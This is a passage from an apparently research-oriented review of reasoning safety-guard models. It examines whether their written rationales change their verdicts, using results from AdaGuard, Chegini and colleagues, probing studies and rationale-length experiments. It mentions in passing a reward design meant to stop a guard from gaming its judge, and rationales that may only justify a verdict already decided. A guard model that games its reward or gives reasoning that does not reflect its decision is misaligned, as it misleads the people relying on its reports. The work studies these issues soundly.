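Accuracy is 87.8% without a rationale and 88.2% with one. Adding the rationale changed 120 verdicts, correcting 62 and making 58 wrong. The net gain of 4 has a standard error of about 11 (the square root of 120), so it could easily be chance. But only 60 items are wrong in both modes, so a guard that used the right mode for every item would reach 94.0%. This improvement is the potential benefit of AdaGuard's third mode.

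To teach the guard when to reason, Kazemi Rad and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which samples several outputs for each prompt and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Whenever the guard calls a policy hard and writes a rationale, they also run it on the same input and policy with reasoning off. This second verdict is the counterfactual: what the guard would have said without the rationale. The reward depends on both verdicts:

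| With the rationale | Without it | Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | wrong | fixed | +1.5 |
| correct | correct | unnecessary | +1.0 on a hard pair, +0.8 on an easy one |
| wrong | wrong | no help | −0.75 |
| wrong | correct | broken | −1.25 |

When the guard skips the rationale, it scores 1.0 for a correct verdict and −0.5 for a wrong one. Compared with skipping, writing a rationale raises the score by 2.0 if it corrects a wrong verdict and lowers it by 2.25 if it makes a correct verdict wrong. By this measure, reasoning helps only where it corrects more verdicts than it makes wrong.

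A judge model also grades each rationale, and its grade can raise or lower the reward by up to half. To keep the guard from exploiting this, a well-written rationale can't reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict or raise the reward for unnecessary reasoning above the reward for a correct answer without reasoning.

Late in training, when the Gemma-based guard wrote a rationale, its verdict changed from wrong to right about 23% of the time and from right to wrong about 17% of the time. For the Nemotron-based guard, the figures were 20% and 18%. The Gemma-based guard was reasoning about roughly half of all policies by then, so its net gain of 6 points on those policies is about 3 points overall.

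The share of changed verdicts, 40%, overstates how much the rationales matter. Both verdicts come from random sampling, so they can differ even if the rationale does nothing. Let $p_{\text{on}}$ and $p_{\text{off}}$ be the probabilities that the guard judges a given pair correctly in each mode. If the two samples are independent, then

$$P(\text{fixed}) - P(\text{broken}) = p_{\text{on}}(1 - p_{\text{off}}) - p_{\text{off}}(1 - p_{\text{on}}) = p_{\text{on}} - p_{\text{off}}.$$

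The share of verdicts fixed minus the share broken is thus a fair estimate of the gain in accuracy. Adding the two shares does not fairly estimate the rationale's influence, because some verdicts change by chance. For example, a guard that guesses at random in both modes would appear to fix 25% of verdicts and break another 25%. Running the guard twice with reasoning off would show how many verdicts change by chance, but Kazemi Rad and colleagues do not report doing this.

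The ablation shows that the guard needs to reason about only a minority of policies. Without the counterfactual reward, it soon reasoned about nearly every policy and reached an F1 of about 80 on individual policies. With the counterfactual reward and the judge, it reasoned about 37% of them and scored 80.0. With the counterfactual reward but no judge, it reasoned about 25% and scored 78.1.

Comparing the guard across training stages overstates the benefit of reasoning. When the guard could choose whether to write a rationale, it did so for 0.4% of policies after fine-tuning and scored 76.5. After reinforcement learning, it did so for 32% and scored 80.1. But reinforcement learning also rewarded correct verdicts directly, so the 3.6-point rise can't all be due to the additional rationales.

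### The same guard at a stricter threshold

All of AdaGuard's scores come from its final verdicts, with no adjustable threshold. Chegini and colleagues at Apple also tested the effect of changing the threshold. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on GuardReasoner's rationales and ran it with and without a rationale on nine safety test sets. The guard's accuracy is 80.6% with a rationale and 76.9% without one. But when the threshold allows at most 1% false positives, the guard does worse with a rationale, catching 13.8% of harmful items compared with 40.0% without one.

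Both modes almost certainly use the same weights. Chegini and colleagues don't say so outright, but they define the modes as two ways of running a model, and their appendix describes a single fine-tuning run in which every example had a rationale. Fine-tuning therefore never trained the guard to answer directly, and its accuracy when it does so is 3.1 points below the original Llama model's 80.0%. With a rationale, the guard beats the original model's direct answers by only 0.6 points, so most of the 3.7-point gap between its two modes exists because fine-tuning made direct answers less accurate. The recall result is more striking given this handicap, since direct answers still do better on that measure.

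The other eight models in the comparison had no such fine-tuning:

| Model | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | Recall at 1% false positives, off | Recall at 1% false positives, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 76.9 | 80.6 | 40.0 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3 1B | 54.5 | 65.8 | 21.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 | 77.7 | 31.8 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.6 | 78.9 | 33.5 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.4 | 81.9 | 32.6 | 30.4 |
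| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5 | 81.8 | 36.1 | 24.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 8.1 |
| K2-Think | 81.7 | 82.4 | 39.8 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B | 81.9 | 80.2 | 39.9 | 22.3 |

With reasoning on, accuracy is higher for seven of the nine models, often by less than a point, but recall at a 1% false positive rate is lower for all nine. The last three models reason by default, and Chegini and colleagues turned this off by inserting an empty reasoning section, which also gives the models an unfamiliar format.

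The reversal leaves open whether reasoning made the fine-tuned guard better at recognising harm or just gave it a better default threshold. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, does not depend on a threshold. The fine-tuned guard's average AUROC is 0.855 with a rationale and 0.884 without, so by this measure it separates harmful from harmless items better when it answers directly.

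OpenAI Moderation supplies almost half of the guard's gain in accuracy, but the gain on this set depends on the threshold. At the default threshold, accuracy is 81.4% with a rationale and 66.6% without. If each mode's threshold is instead set so that it wrongly flags 5% of harmless items, recall is 55.0% with a rationale and 74.9% without. The guard's accuracy, recall and false-positive rate together imply that about 31% of the items are harmful, so accuracy at the new thresholds is about 83% with a rationale and 89% without. Changing only the thresholds therefore turns a 15-point lead for reasoning into a 6-point deficit. Choosing such a threshold requires some labelled harmless examples but no further training.

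A rationale can also make a model more lenient. The original Llama 3 8B wrongly flags 1,095 harmless items when it answers directly. With a rationale, it clears 705 of them but wrongly flags 63 others, leaving 453 false alarms. Its accuracy still falls by 2.3 points when it reasons, although Chegini and colleagues use these counts to illustrate how reasoning raises accuracy. If the counts cover all nine test sets, the model must also have missed nearly 1,000 more harmful items with a rationale than without one.

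### Why scores near 0 and 1 reduce recall

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss of recall to polarized scores. When the fine-tuned guard writes a rationale, most of its scores fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, including scores for items it misclassifies. Without a rationale, more scores fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and the scores for misclassified items tend to be less extreme.

With a rationale, the guard wrongly flags 15.3% of harmless items at the default threshold. To reduce this to 1%, the threshold must rise above the scores of at least 143 of every 153 false alarms. Most of these scores are close to 1, so the threshold must be too. It then also excludes most of the harmful items that the guard had correctly flagged, and recall drops from 76.9% to 13.8%. When mistakes have middling scores, a higher threshold can remove them and keep the clearest harmful cases.

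Spreading the scores out again wouldn't help. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* points out that recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, which rescaling doesn't change. Among scores near 1, that order is a poor guide to which items are harmful.

One reason may be that the usual score depends on a single rationale. Suppose that 99% of the rationales a guard could generate for one item would support "harmful", compared with 60% for another. In both cases, the guard will usually generate a rationale that supports "harmful", and the verdict that follows will score near 1. The score then doesn't distinguish the clear case from the doubtful one.

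Averaging the scores from the two modes can restore some of it. Chegini and colleagues give each mode equal weight:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{\text{on}} + s_{\text{off}}\right).$$

When $s_{\text{on}}$ is close to 1, $s$ is approximately $0.5 + s_{\text{off}}/2$. The rationale's verdict then determines which items reach the upper half of the scale, and the direct score determines their order within it. The direct score adds little computation because it needs no written reasoning.

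The largest improvement Chegini and colleagues highlight is on a related task, checking whether an answer about Covid-19 is faithful to its source. QwQ-32B's recall at 1% false positives is 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it, and 79.2% when the two modes' scores are averaged. Averaging helps less on the safety tests. For Qwen2.5 7B, it slightly beats both modes on accuracy (79.2%) and recall (34.3%). For Qwen2.5 32B, it gives the best accuracy, 82.2%, but its recall of 33.0% is 3.1 points below that of direct answers. They report no averaged scores for the fine-tuned Llama guard, which has the most recall to recover.

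They also told models to answer "unsafe" only when they were at least a given percentage certain. Asking for 90% certainty raised QwQ-32B's recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% with reasoning on, but models generally still did better when they answered directly.

The measured effect of reasoning also depends on the choice of score. When QwQ-32B states its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, reasoning raises recall at 1% false positives from 10.0% to 15.5%. With token probabilities from the same prompts as the score, reasoning lowers recall from 30.6% to 16.8%. Stated confidence takes only a few distinct values, so items often share a score that a threshold can't split, and recall is zero on several test sets.

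Recall at such a low false-positive rate is noisy on small test sets. XSTest has about 370 harmless responses, so the guard can wrongly flag only three of them, and a few unusual items can decide the result. On that set, the fine-tuned Llama guard catches 78.2% of harmful responses without a rationale and none with one. The averages are more reliable, and the gap persists at looser limits. At a 5% false-positive rate, the guard's recall is 46.0% with a rationale and 62.6% without one.

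*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* reports a similar contrast. At a 1% false positive rate, recall was 10.1% for a reasoning guard and 44.8% for LeanGuard, the paper's label-only encoder. The two guards have different architectures, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning, but it shows that a guard trained only on labels can keep much more of its recall at a strict threshold than a reasoning guard does.

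### GPT-4 with a step-by-step prompt

Before guards had separate modes, researchers could only ask a general model to think step by step. Liu and colleagues tested this prompt on two OpenAI models without fine-tuning them. The average F1 of GPT-4o rose by 4.90 points, from 73.72 to 78.62, while the older GPT-4 gained 0.28, from 79.57 to 79.85. GPT-4o with the step-by-step prompt still scored lower than GPT-4 without it.

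Much of GPT-4o's gain seems to come from fewer false alarms. Its F1 rose by 14.5 points on OpenAI Moderation and by 21.8 on XSTest's responses, both of which contain many harmless items. On HarmBench's prompts, which are all harmful, its F1 fell from 82.27 to 81.98, equivalent to missing one more prompt out of 239.

This pattern could come from better judgement of harmless text or from fewer declined requests, because Liu and colleagues scored each declined request as a harmful verdict or a refusal. They report one rate of declined requests for each model, not separate rates for the two prompts, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

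## Whether the written reasoning changes the verdict

When a guard writes a rationale for the tiger exchange and then labels the response harmful, the rationale may have produced the verdict, or it may only justify a verdict that the guard's internal state had already determined by the end of the input. Comparing scores with reasoning on and off can't isolate the effect of the words, because writing a rationale also gives the guard a few hundred extra steps of computation, which might help whatever the words are.

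### The argument that the verdict comes first

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* argues that the rationale is mostly justification, and it starts from information theory. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the correct label and $R$ the rationale. The guard produces $R$ from $X$ and some random sampling that has nothing to do with $Y$. For anyone who already has $X$, the rationale therefore carries no further information about the label:

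$$I(Y; R \mid X) = 0.$$

This equation is true but proves little, as the paper acknowledges, because it concerns information, not computation. Two long numbers determine their product, yet most people multiply them more reliably on paper. The equation also holds if $R$ stands for the guard's own hidden layers, which compute everything from the input and are clearly useful.

Let $\hat y_0$ be the verdict the guard would give without a rationale and $\hat y$ the verdict it gives after writing one. The rest of the argument depends on the paper's empirical premise that the two agree with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. The paper bases this on GuardReasoner's training, in which the rationales support the correct label and the DPO stage favors outputs that end in that label. But such training ties the rationale to the verdict that follows it without tying either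 of them to $\hat y_0$, which fine-tuning on rationales never trains directly.

To measure $\varepsilon$, the paper samples several rationales for each input and takes a majority vote. The final verdict changes on 5.08% of inputs. This shows how often the rationales lead to different verdicts, but not how often those verdicts differ from $\hat y_0$. Suppose a guard would call 100 inputs harmful without a rationale, but every rationale it could write for them leads to "harmless". Resampling would change none of these verdicts, even though writing a rationale had reversed all 100.

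The 5.08% is some evidence that rationales affect verdicts. If the guard always picks the most probable label after its rationale, the verdict can change only because the rationale changed, so on at least one input in twenty the verdict depends on which rationale the guard wrote. A direct estimate of $\varepsilon$ would compare each verdict with the one the same guard gives with reasoning off. The comparisons of that kind in the previous section found many more changes, though sampling and unfamiliar output formats caused some of them.

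Even if $\varepsilon$ were 5%, rationales could still make a guard usefully more accurate. Suppose a guard would misjudge 15% of inputs without a rationale. Under the paper's premise, rationales could overturn its verdicts on up to 5% of all inputs. If all of those verdicts were wrong, the error rate would fall to 10%. That five-point gain would be large compared with the differences in most of the same-base comparisons. A corollary in the paper says the guard must still misjudge at least $(1-\varepsilon) \times 15\%$ of inputs, or 14.25%, but this follows only if rationales overturn at most 5% of the wrong verdicts.

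The paper's other test uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's hidden state. The probe is trained to recognise a harmful verdict from the hidden state at the moment the guard gives it, then applied to an early and a middle token of the rationale. Its confidence in "harmful" is about 0.67 at both the early token and the verdict, and the paper concludes that the verdict is fixed before the guard writes its rationale.

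A flat line at 0.67 doesn't establish that. If the figure is an average over inputs, rises on some could cancel falls on others. If it describes individual inputs, it doesn't match the guard's output very well, because a reasoning guard usually gives its verdict a probability close to 0 or 1 after a full rationale. A probe that returned 0.67 for every hidden state would also produce a flat line. Establishing the claim requires measuring the share of inputs on which the early reading matches the final verdict.

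An early signal is also unsurprising. The paper reports that a single linear projection of its label-only encoder's representation separates harmful from harmless items with an AUROC of 0.926, so most inputs contain signs of harm or harmlessness that are easy to detect. A probe would find those signs early even in a guard whose rationale changed the verdict on the remaining difficult cases.

### Confidence that climbs as the rationale unfolds

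Chegini and colleagues measured the model's output directly by cutting a rationale off after each token, appending the opening of the answer field and reading the probability of "Unsafe". Their main example is a harmless ToxicChat prompt judged by Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning. The probability starts at 9% and reaches 99% as the rationale proceeds. The model's answer changes from "Safe" to "Unsafe", so in this case the early answer did not determine the verdict.

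Chegini and colleagues then averaged such trajectories over false positives (harmless items that a model ends up flagging) for the original Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and the Llama guard they had fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's rationales. In all three, the average probability of "Unsafe" rises steadily towards certainty. They take this to show that reasoning systematically inflates confidence in errors.

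Selecting only false positives would produce a rise like this even if reasoning had no general tendency to inflate confidence. For example, 100 harmless inputs might all start with a 30% probability of being judged harmful. If the rationale pushes 30 of them to 100% and the other 70 to 0%, the average over all 100 stays at 30%, but the average over the 30 false positives rises from 30% to 100%. To show that reasoning inflates confidence in general, Chegini and colleagues would also need the trajectories of harmless items that the model classified correctly. The same Llama model cleared many of its own false alarms when it reasoned, so the probability must have fallen on those items.

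These trajectories show that the written reasoning can shift the verdict in either direction, but the size of the shift is less certain. Models are rarely trained to answer mid-sentence, so the earliest readings may be unreliable, and part of the rise may come from the return to a familiar format.

The flat probe result and the rising probability are compatible, partly because they may cover different items. The fine-tuned Llama guard wrongly flags only a minority of harmless items. A rise in probability on those items could disappear in an average over all inputs, especially if the probability falls on harmful items that the guard misses.

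A probe detects whether the hidden state contains information about harm, while a forced answer shows which label the model would give at that point. For a question about killing a Python process, the early hidden state might contain a strong harm signal from the word "kill" even if the model would already answer "Safe". The signal could also be weak when the model would answer "Unsafe". Neither paper reports both measurements on the same guard and items.

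Differences between the models could also matter, since the rise from 9% to 99% comes from a model with no guard training. But the average also rises for the Llama guard, which was trained on the same collection of rationales as the guards in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*. So a guard trained on rationales can still change its early answer on some items.

### Early decisions in models that answer users

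Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) ran more complete tests in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, but on models that answer users, not on guard models. They checked whether four open reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, refused or complied with requests. They used guard models only to label the finished responses.

A probe on the hidden state of the first reasoning token predicts the final outcome with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances, is 76% to 88%. A similar classifier given only the first word does little better than chance, so the signal is in the hidden state rather than the word. The signal appears near the end of the prompt. This is much stronger evidence for an early decision than a flat average, although the probe still gets between one in eight and one in four outcomes wrong.

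Ri and colleagues also sampled eight reasoning passages for each prompt, cut them at several points and generated eight final responses from each cut. They measured disagreement with

$$4q(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the share of the eight responses that refuse. The measure is 0 if all eight agree and 1 if they split evenly. Its average is below 0.2 when only the first 20% of the reasoning is kept, and it falls further with longer prefixes. Ri and colleagues conclude that later reasoning mostly completes a decision that the prefix has already set.

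That conclusion has the same gap as the resampling test in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*. All eight responses could refuse after 20% of the reasoning and all eight could comply after the full reasoning, and the measure would be 0 at both points even though the verdict had reversed. The change in $q$ between cuts would be more informative than the spread at each cut.

Comparing each model with reasoning on and off avoids this problem. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 responses per prompt in each mode and compared the majority outcomes. Depending on the model and the set of prompts, reasoning changed the outcome for 3% to 30% of prompts. But no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Three complied more with both, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. This pattern looks more like a shifted refusal threshold than better judgement.

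Ri and colleagues also tested individual passages of reasoning. Three language models marked each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning passages contained at least one swing from one side to the other. For each swing, they cut the reasoning just before and just after it and generated 100 responses from each cut. Between 71% and 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. About three quarters occurred when at least 95% of the responses already had the same outcome.

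A swing without a statistically significant effect may still have a small one, because with 100 responses on each side and a refusal rate near 50%, a difference has to reach about 14 percentage points to be significant. Among swings that did have a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested, so the written reasoning sometimes affects the response.

These results may not carry over to guards. A chatbot's safety training can make refusal depend heavily on the first few tokens of a response. A guard labels text it didn't write, sometimes under rules that weren't in its training data, and is fine-tuned to write an argument before the label.

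### Verdicts that contradict the rationale

Some guards give verdicts that contradict their own written reasoning. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, found such contradictions in both directions. In under-enforcement, the rationale identifies a harm but the verdict is "safe", and in over-enforcement, the rationale describes a harmless request but the verdict is "unsafe". In these cases, at least, the guard doesn't simply base its verdict on the conclusion it wrote.

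Wang and colleagues tried to strengthen the connection between the written rationale and the verdict. They identified the attention heads most involved in producing each, then trained the guard to keep those heads' activity close to the pattern in consistent examples. This stage raised the 7B guard's average F1 by 0.5 points on prompts and 0.9 points on responses.

A more consistent guard can be less accurate. A version of ConsisGuard trained with DPO scored higher than the final version on the paper's automated measure of consistency, 9.65 against 9.36 on prompts, but its F1 was 0.9 points lower. The measure covers whether the rationale applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from the rationale. The evaluator can rate a guard highly on both even when its verdict disagrees with the test set's label.

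Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, had two annotators check the reasoning of a guard called ARBITER on 200 prompts. ARBITER writes a short case for the prompt being safe, another for it being unsafe, and a deliberation of up to 40 tokens comparing the two. It then names the winning case in one word and gives its label. The deliberation agreed with the label about 85% of the time, while the one-word winner agreed with it 99.5% of the time.

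Some of the remaining 15% may be deliberations that favoured neither case rather than contradictions. About the same share of outputs failed a check that each of the three passages served its purpose, which for the deliberation includes reaching a decision.

High agreement between a guard's written reasoning and its verdict wouldn't prove that the reasoning produced the verdict. The two would agree perfectly even if the verdict was already determined and the reasoning merely defended it. To find out whether the reasoning affects the verdict, researchers have to change the reasoning and keep the input the same.

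### Controls that separate the words from the computation

Four controls do this by replacing part or all of the rationale before the guard gives its verdict:

| Control | What the guard reads in place of its rationale | What the control tests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Only the first part of the rationale | When the verdict stops changing | A shorter text also means less computation |
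| Filler | Meaningless tokens, such as dots | Whether extra computation helps without words | The guard has never learned to use the dots |
| Swap | A rationale written for another input | Whether the verdict follows the text or the input | The text may plainly concern another case |
| Inserted error | The rationale with one false step | Whether a mistake carries through to the verdict | The guard may notice and correct it |

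For the tiger exchange, a swap could replace the guard's rationale with one written for a chatbot that sent the user to a licensed animal sanctuary. If the guard then judged the advice to steal a tiger safe, its verdict would have followed the rationale rather than the conversation. To test an inserted error, we could add a false claim to the original rationale that the zoo was giving its tigers away.

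*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adapts a 2023 filler test in which Lanham and colleagues replaced the rationale with ellipses. The adapted version replaces the whole rationale with a single "..." and counts the rationale as faithful if the answer changes. But this removes nearly all of the extra computation along with the words, so a changed answer can't show whether the words or the computation mattered. Separating the two requires about as many filler tokens as the rationale had, and preferably a guard trained with such tokens.

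*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) examines another weakness of swaps and inserted errors. When corrupted reasoning changes a model's answer, the model may just be copying an answer stated in the text. A guard's rationale may well end with a sentence such as "so the response is harmful". If the swapped text includes that sentence, the verdict could flip even if the rest of the argument has no influence. A careful tester would delete any statement of the conclusion before making the swap. ARBITER's label almost always matches the one-word winner before it, so a test on ARBITER would have to remove that word too.

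Whether the reasoning changes the verdict also depends on how difficult the item is. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B requests for music playlists, some of them hateful or harmful. They inserted a flawed step halfway through the model's reasoning, let it write the rest, and tracked a safety signal in its hidden states. The signal quickly returned to its earlier course in the cases they call easy, but the change persisted in hard cases. In one case, the flawed step changed the decision on a harmless request for classic rock.

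Li and colleagues defined hard cases as those in which the inserted error changed the outcome, so their results can't show that difficulty causes a model to rely on its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) addresses that question on general tasks and concludes that difficulty affects the causal role of the reasoning. A test on guard models should therefore report easy and hard items separately, because many obvious cases could hide an effect on the few doubtful ones.

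Researchers seem to have run only one of the four controls, truncation, on a guard's written rationale, and there appear to be no published tests with filler, swapped rationales or inserted errors. Chegini and colleagues in effect tested truncation by taking token-by-token readings for the fine-tuned Llama guard, but they report averages only for false positives. Islam and colleagues write that existing reasoning guards generally come without analyses of whether their explanations are faithful. Their own test on ARBITER deletes suspicious phrases from the user's prompt, so it measures reliance on the input rather than on the rationale.

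It remains untested whether a guard that writes out its reasoning uses what the words say. Two experiments with latent reasoning come close to testing this. One swapped LR-Guard's latent states between examples, but those states contain no readable argument. In the other, which used RealGuard's retrained controls, latent steps without rationale text scored at least as well as written rationales at all three model sizes. Extra computation can therefore match the written text on standard tests, at least in guards that have already learned from rationales. Swapping written reasoning between examples or inserting errors into it could test whether its content matters in released models such as GuardReasoner 8B, without further training.

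## How accuracy changes with the length of the reasoning

Several teams have tried the simpler experiment of varying how much a guard writes. If writing a rationale helps because the guard works through the case as it writes, limiting it to one sentence should reduce its accuracy, and allowing it several pages might increase it.

### Three ways to vary length

One method is to shorten the training rationales to several lengths and train a separate guard on each. The base model and examples can stay the same, but the verdict's share of the terms in the loss changes. A verdict of about 17 tokens makes up about 5% of the terms with a 300-token rationale and more than half with a 15-token one. Shorter rationales therefore train the guard less on reasoning and relatively more on labelling.

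Another way to vary the length is to change an effort setting at inference, which keeps the weights fixed. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have low, medium and high effort, which *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) describes as a length budget for the chain of thought. How much of the budget is used still depends on the model. On questions that test for social bias, *BiasTrace* (2026) measured an average of 86 reasoning tokens from gpt-oss-120b at medium effort and 24 at low effort. The median at low effort was 0, so at least half of those answers had no reasoning. Comparing effort levels can therefore partly mean comparing answers with and without reasoning.

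Guards write longer rationales for hard inputs, so comparing a guard's long and short outputs from a single run is misleading, even though this method takes the least compute. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that reasoning models judging pairs of offensive posts sometimes wrote five to ten times as much when the two posts were similarly offensive. People also took longer to judge such pairs.

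Suppose a guard writes 100 tokens on each of 800 easy items and gets 95% of them right, then writes 500 tokens on each of 200 hard items and gets 70% right. Its accuracy is 25 points lower with long rationales than with short ones. But if a 100-token limit would have cut its accuracy on the hard items to 60%, the extra length raised accuracy on those items by 10 points. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, shows the same pattern in real models. The gpt-oss models score higher at high effort than at medium, yet they also spend more tokens on the questions they get wrong than on those they get right.

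### Rationales cut to one sentence

Sreedhar and colleagues started with rationales from DeepSeek-R1 that averaged 15 sentences and about 300 tokens. They had DeepSeek-R1 rephrase or summarise each one to fit a fixed budget of between 1 and 10 sentences, then fine-tuned a guard for each budget. They also checked that the word count rose with the budget, in case DeepSeek-R1 was packing the same content into fewer, longer sentences. The one-sentence rationales averaged about 15 tokens. For the tiger exchange, such a rationale might be, "The assistant recommends stealing an animal from a zoo, which is a crime."

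On the standard tests, longer rationales brought no significant benefit. The Llama guard averages 84.1 with one sentence and 84.1 at full length. On custom policies it averages 85.4 with one sentence and 87.8 at full length. The table adds the guards that write no rationale, and two further comparisons:

| Base model and training set | Rationale at inference | Standard tests | Custom policies | CoSA only |
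|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildGuardMix | none (label-only guard) | 83.2 | 84.5 | 81.8 |
| | none (dual-mode guard) | 84.7 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| | one sentence | 84.1 | 85.4 | 83.7 |
| | full length | 84.1 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AEGIS 2.0 | one sentence | 83.6 | 84.3 | 81.0 |
| | full length | 84.6 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, WildGuardMix | none (label-only guard) | 80.7 | 83.1 | 81.8 |
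| | one sentence | 83.2 | 84.0 | 81.9 |
| | full length | 83.0 | 83.4 | 83.7 |

The averages on the standard tests are equal because differences on individual tests cancel out. Full-length rationales lower the Llama guard's score on the AEGIS 2.0 responses by 4.2 points, while one-sentence rationales lower it by only 0.7. But the one-sentence guard scores 3.0 points lower than the full-length guard on WildGuardTest's responses and 2.4 points lower on OpenAI Moderation.

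The whole gap on custom policies comes from CoSA, whose settings relax or reverse ordinary rules. On the DynaGuard policies, the two Llama guards trained on WildGuardMix each average 87.6. Their CoSA averages differ by 4.5 points, which is too much to come from variation between generations. In CoSA, the one-sentence guard falls furthest behind in the game that allows slurs (76.5 against 86.5) and in the book setting (85.0 against 94.7), but it leads by 2.7 points in the prosecutor's office.

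Sreedhar and colleagues write that Gemma's one-sentence guard also does slightly worse than the full-length one on custom policies, but their scores put it slightly ahead, 84.0 to 83.4. It scores 3.6 points higher on DynaGuard and 1.8 lower on CoSA. Llama's one-sentence guard also scores lower on CoSA, but its other results differ from Gemma's. The full-length guard scores higher on CoSA in all three pairs in the table.

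On CoSA, guards that write one sentence of reasoning score barely higher than guards that write none. The Llama guard that writes one sentence scores 83.7, and the dual-mode guard, which was trained on full rationales but writes none, scores 83.2. Gemma's one-sentence guard scores 0.1 points higher than its label-only guard. Improving accuracy on these policies seems to take more than a conclusion and a reason. Three sentences might be enough, but this is unknown because Sreedhar and colleagues report scores for the intermediate budgets only on the standard tests.

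A different way of training for brevity gave a less favourable result. *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a guard for images and text, and the guard's outputs tend to lengthen as its reward rises. A variant with a length constraint uses about 10% fewer tokens but loses 1% to 2% in F1, whereas NVIDIA's guard lost nothing on standard tests after a 95% cut. The tasks differ, though, and a reward for brevity can also make training less focused on correct verdicts. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which extends the approach to video and audio, describes a reward meant to keep reasoning concise without discouraging the model from reasoning through difficult cases.

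### gpt-oss-safeguard at three effort levels

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to label content under a policy in the input. Kazemi Rad and colleagues ran the 20-billion-parameter model at each effort level as a baseline for AdaGuard:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 199 | 570 | 1,600 |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 85.1 | 83.7 | 73.9 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
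| WildGuardTest | 87.4 | 86.0 | 77.4 |
| Sorry-Bench | 94.1 | 93.8 | 83.9 |
| XSTest | 89.4 | 89.6 | 83.0 |
| Average of these five | 91.2 | 90.6 | 82.8 |
| Unseen policies | 86.7 | 86.6 | 77.7 |

From low to medium effort, output length nearly triples and the average score falls by 0.6 points. This is consistent with NVIDIA's tests of sentence budgets, where scores stayed roughly flat. Scores on the unseen policies, which cover familiar subjects, don't improve either, unlike those on CoSA.

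The fall of 7.8 points at high effort is harder to attribute to reasoning itself. Scores drop by between 4.0 and 9.9 points on all six test sets, including HarmBench, where the model makes no mistakes when it uses a fraction of the tokens. Longer reasoning might occasionally lead a model to change a correct verdict, but a technical failure would also produce losses this widespread. The model might reach an output limit before giving its verdict, or give it in a form that the scoring program can't read.

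Kazemi Rad and colleagues report neither an output limit nor a rate of unreadable answers for the baselines, so the cause of the drop in F1 is unknown. Truncation could explain it. If every failed output counted as an error, and F1 moved roughly in line with accuracy, failures on about 9% of items would be enough to lower F1 from 90.6 to 82.8. The limit may have been 4,096 tokens, the one they set for AdaGuard's counterfactual answers during training. If 9% of outputs reached that limit, the other 91% would need to average about 1,350 tokens to give the overall mean of 1,600, which is plausible. Counting the outputs without a verdict, or repeating the run with a higher limit, would show whether truncation caused the drop.

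OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) doesn't show how reasoning effort affects moderation accuracy. It gives the 20b model an F1 of 82.9 on OpenAI Moderation and 79.9 on ToxicChat, without stating the effort level. It separates the levels only for a multiple-choice knowledge test in 14 languages, where the same model averages 72.2 at low effort, 75.6 at medium and 76.8 at high. High effort evidently doesn't reduce accuracy in general, but that test runs the model as a chatbot, and OpenAI cautions that it doesn't directly assess classification under a policy.

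Only the low and medium results from this experiment are therefore usable. Their token counts slightly overstate the length of the reasoning because they include the verdicts and their formatting. AdaGuard outputs 116 tokens even with reasoning off.

### Interdependent rules and unfamiliar frameworks

More reasoning effort does help on policies that are harder to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,000 conversations, each with three versions of a policy. The model has to return the exact set of rules that the conversation violates, usually five to seven.

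At level 0, each rule stands alone. In one example, a chatbot that advises on using a named person's social media posts must say that it isn't giving legal advice. Level 1 adds exceptions and conditions. In the example, the rule no longer applies when there is a looming deadline and pressure from an editor, but the chatbot must then tell the user to stop compiling data until a lawyer has cleared it. Level 2 rewrites rules of this kind in an invented framework with its own concepts and vocabulary, so that the model can't rely on what it already knows about safety policies.

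The main score, the rule matching rate, gives partial credit. Let $G$ be the correct set of violated rules, $\mathrm{FP}$ the number of rules the model wrongly includes and $\mathrm{FN}$ the number it misses. The answer counts as a match at threshold $\tau$ if

$$\max(\mathrm{FP}, \mathrm{FN}) \le \lfloor (1-\tau)\,|G| \rfloor,$$

and the score averages the matches over $\tau = 0.7, 0.8, 0.9$ and $1.0$. With six violated rules, a perfect answer earns full credit, an answer that misses one rule earns half, and an answer that misses two earns nothing.

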